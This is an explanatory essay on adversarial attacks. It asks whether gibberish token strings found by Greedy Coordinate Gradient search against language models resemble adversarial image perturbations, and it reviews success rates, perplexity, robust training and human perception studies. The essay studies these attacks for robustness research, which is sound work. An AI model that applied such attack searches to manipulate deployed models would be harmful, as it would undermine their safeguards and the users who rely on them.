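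*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) explains why the image method does not transfer directly to text. The gradient at one token lacks the context of the sentence, much as one pixel does not show what an image contains. The method also compares gradients for every class, which is impractical when each token in a large vocabulary is a class.

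Gabrielli and colleagues trained small language models to predict the next token and, at the same time, to recover input tokens from the gradients. The models had three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and were trained on simple children's stories. The researchers compared six versions of this training with ordinary training, then used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for strings that would lead to a given continuation.

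The strings that worked on the six new versions were still far from readable text. Their average perplexity, measured with a separate language model, ranged from 8,322 to 12,345 across the versions. That is lower than the average of 17,344 for strings that worked on the ordinary model, but natural openings had a perplexity of about 44.

The result is only weak evidence against the account, because a fair test requires robust models, and five of the six new versions would not count as robust by the standards used for image classifiers. The search succeeded 95.9% of the time on the ordinary model and still succeeded 82.8% to 89.3% of the time on those five.

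Attacks on the sixth version succeeded only 0.8% of the time, and retraining gave the same result. But its gradients were less informative than the ordinary model's. When the researchers used gradients to reconstruct missing openings, they recovered 2.9% of the tokens with this version and 20.9% with the ordinary model. The sixth version may resist attacks because its gradients do little to guide the search. Even with the best version, they recovered 22.5% of the tokens, barely more than with the ordinary model.

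A token search might well produce unreadable strings even from a perfectly robust model, because it does not select for readable text. An image attack makes small changes to a photograph, so any structure in the gradient remains visible. A token search turns the gradient into a series of separate swaps, which could easily destroy that structure.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found more encouraging results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The researchers searched for text whose embedding matched that of a hidden caption, using both ordinary and robust text encoders. For one encoder, the search recovered 34.4% of the caption's words with the ordinary version and 46.4% with the robust version. Robust encoders also did better on every other measure.

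The test used 100 captions and counted recovered words without regard to their order. Its search also had to match a whole caption, while an attack only has to change an output. Still, the result suggests that robust training can make a text model's representations easier to turn back into words. Nobody seems to have tested whether the strings that fool a text classifier become more readable when the classifier is adversarially trained, which would be the closest match to the image result.

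### Whether people respond too

The image account assumes that people cannot use the patterns in a perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by showing people two altered versions of the same photograph with no time limit. In one experiment, for example, they pushed one version of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked which version looked more like a cat in some questions, and which looked more like a truck in others.

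Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, slightly more often than chance. A network not used to make the perturbations favoured the same version 85.3% of the time. The question changed while the images stayed the same, so people could not have got their result just by choosing the more distorted image.

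The effect is tiny, but it is evidence that the perturbations contain real patterns, because an accident of one network's weights should not push people towards the target class. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. On this view, the patterns are very hard for people to use, but not completely invisible.

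Earlier results were less consistent. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate a machine's label for many kinds of fooling image, including some that look like television static, the closest image equivalent to a string of gibberish. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied by person and image. It fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for factors like the choice of images and the answers on offer. Some people had apparently guessed from superficial features like colour.

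Researchers do not appear to have run a comparable test with unreadable text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) examines whether edits are fair and natural by asking whether people still give an altered text its original label and whether they suspect that a computer changed it. The nearest counterpart is *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), which compares people's judgements with models' judgements on sentence pairs about which the models disagree. It doesn't test whether a string biases a reader towards a label.

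A closer test could show people the same neutral review twice, once with a string that pushes a classifier towards "positive" and once with a string that pushes it towards "negative". Half the questions would ask which version seemed more positive, and the other half which seemed more negative. A control could use the same tokens in random order. The test would need about 5,600 independent judgements for 52% agreement with the classifier to be three standard errors above chance, and more in practice because judgements from the same person or about the same string are correlated.

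Agreement far above chance would suggest that the strings have readable content, as "nobody" does. If people were at chance but separately trained classifiers responded to the strings, a hidden feature would be more plausible. If only the original classifier responded, the strings would look like artefacts.

### How far the analogy goes

The analogy between token strings and image perturbations holds best as a description of attacks. In both domains, a search can exploit a model's sensitivity to changes that people consider irrelevant, and attacks that have to work on many inputs often contain recognisable patterns. Continuous attacks have more bits available than token attacks, which helps explain why they succeed much more easily.

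The analogy between text strings and image perturbations fails when researchers use it to infer why an attack works. A small image perturbation can hardly add a visible object, so image researchers can treat a successful attack as initial evidence of a non-robust feature. Text researchers first have to rule out readable shortcuts and recoverable meaning, because a string can work by including a readable word.

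The studies of robust models and human responses leave the analogy largely untested, because the supposedly robust language models were mostly not robust and the human studies of text addressed different questions. The clearest gap is that nobody has measured how much a new classifier could learn from strings made for single inputs, even though perturbations made for single images carry the strongest useful signal.
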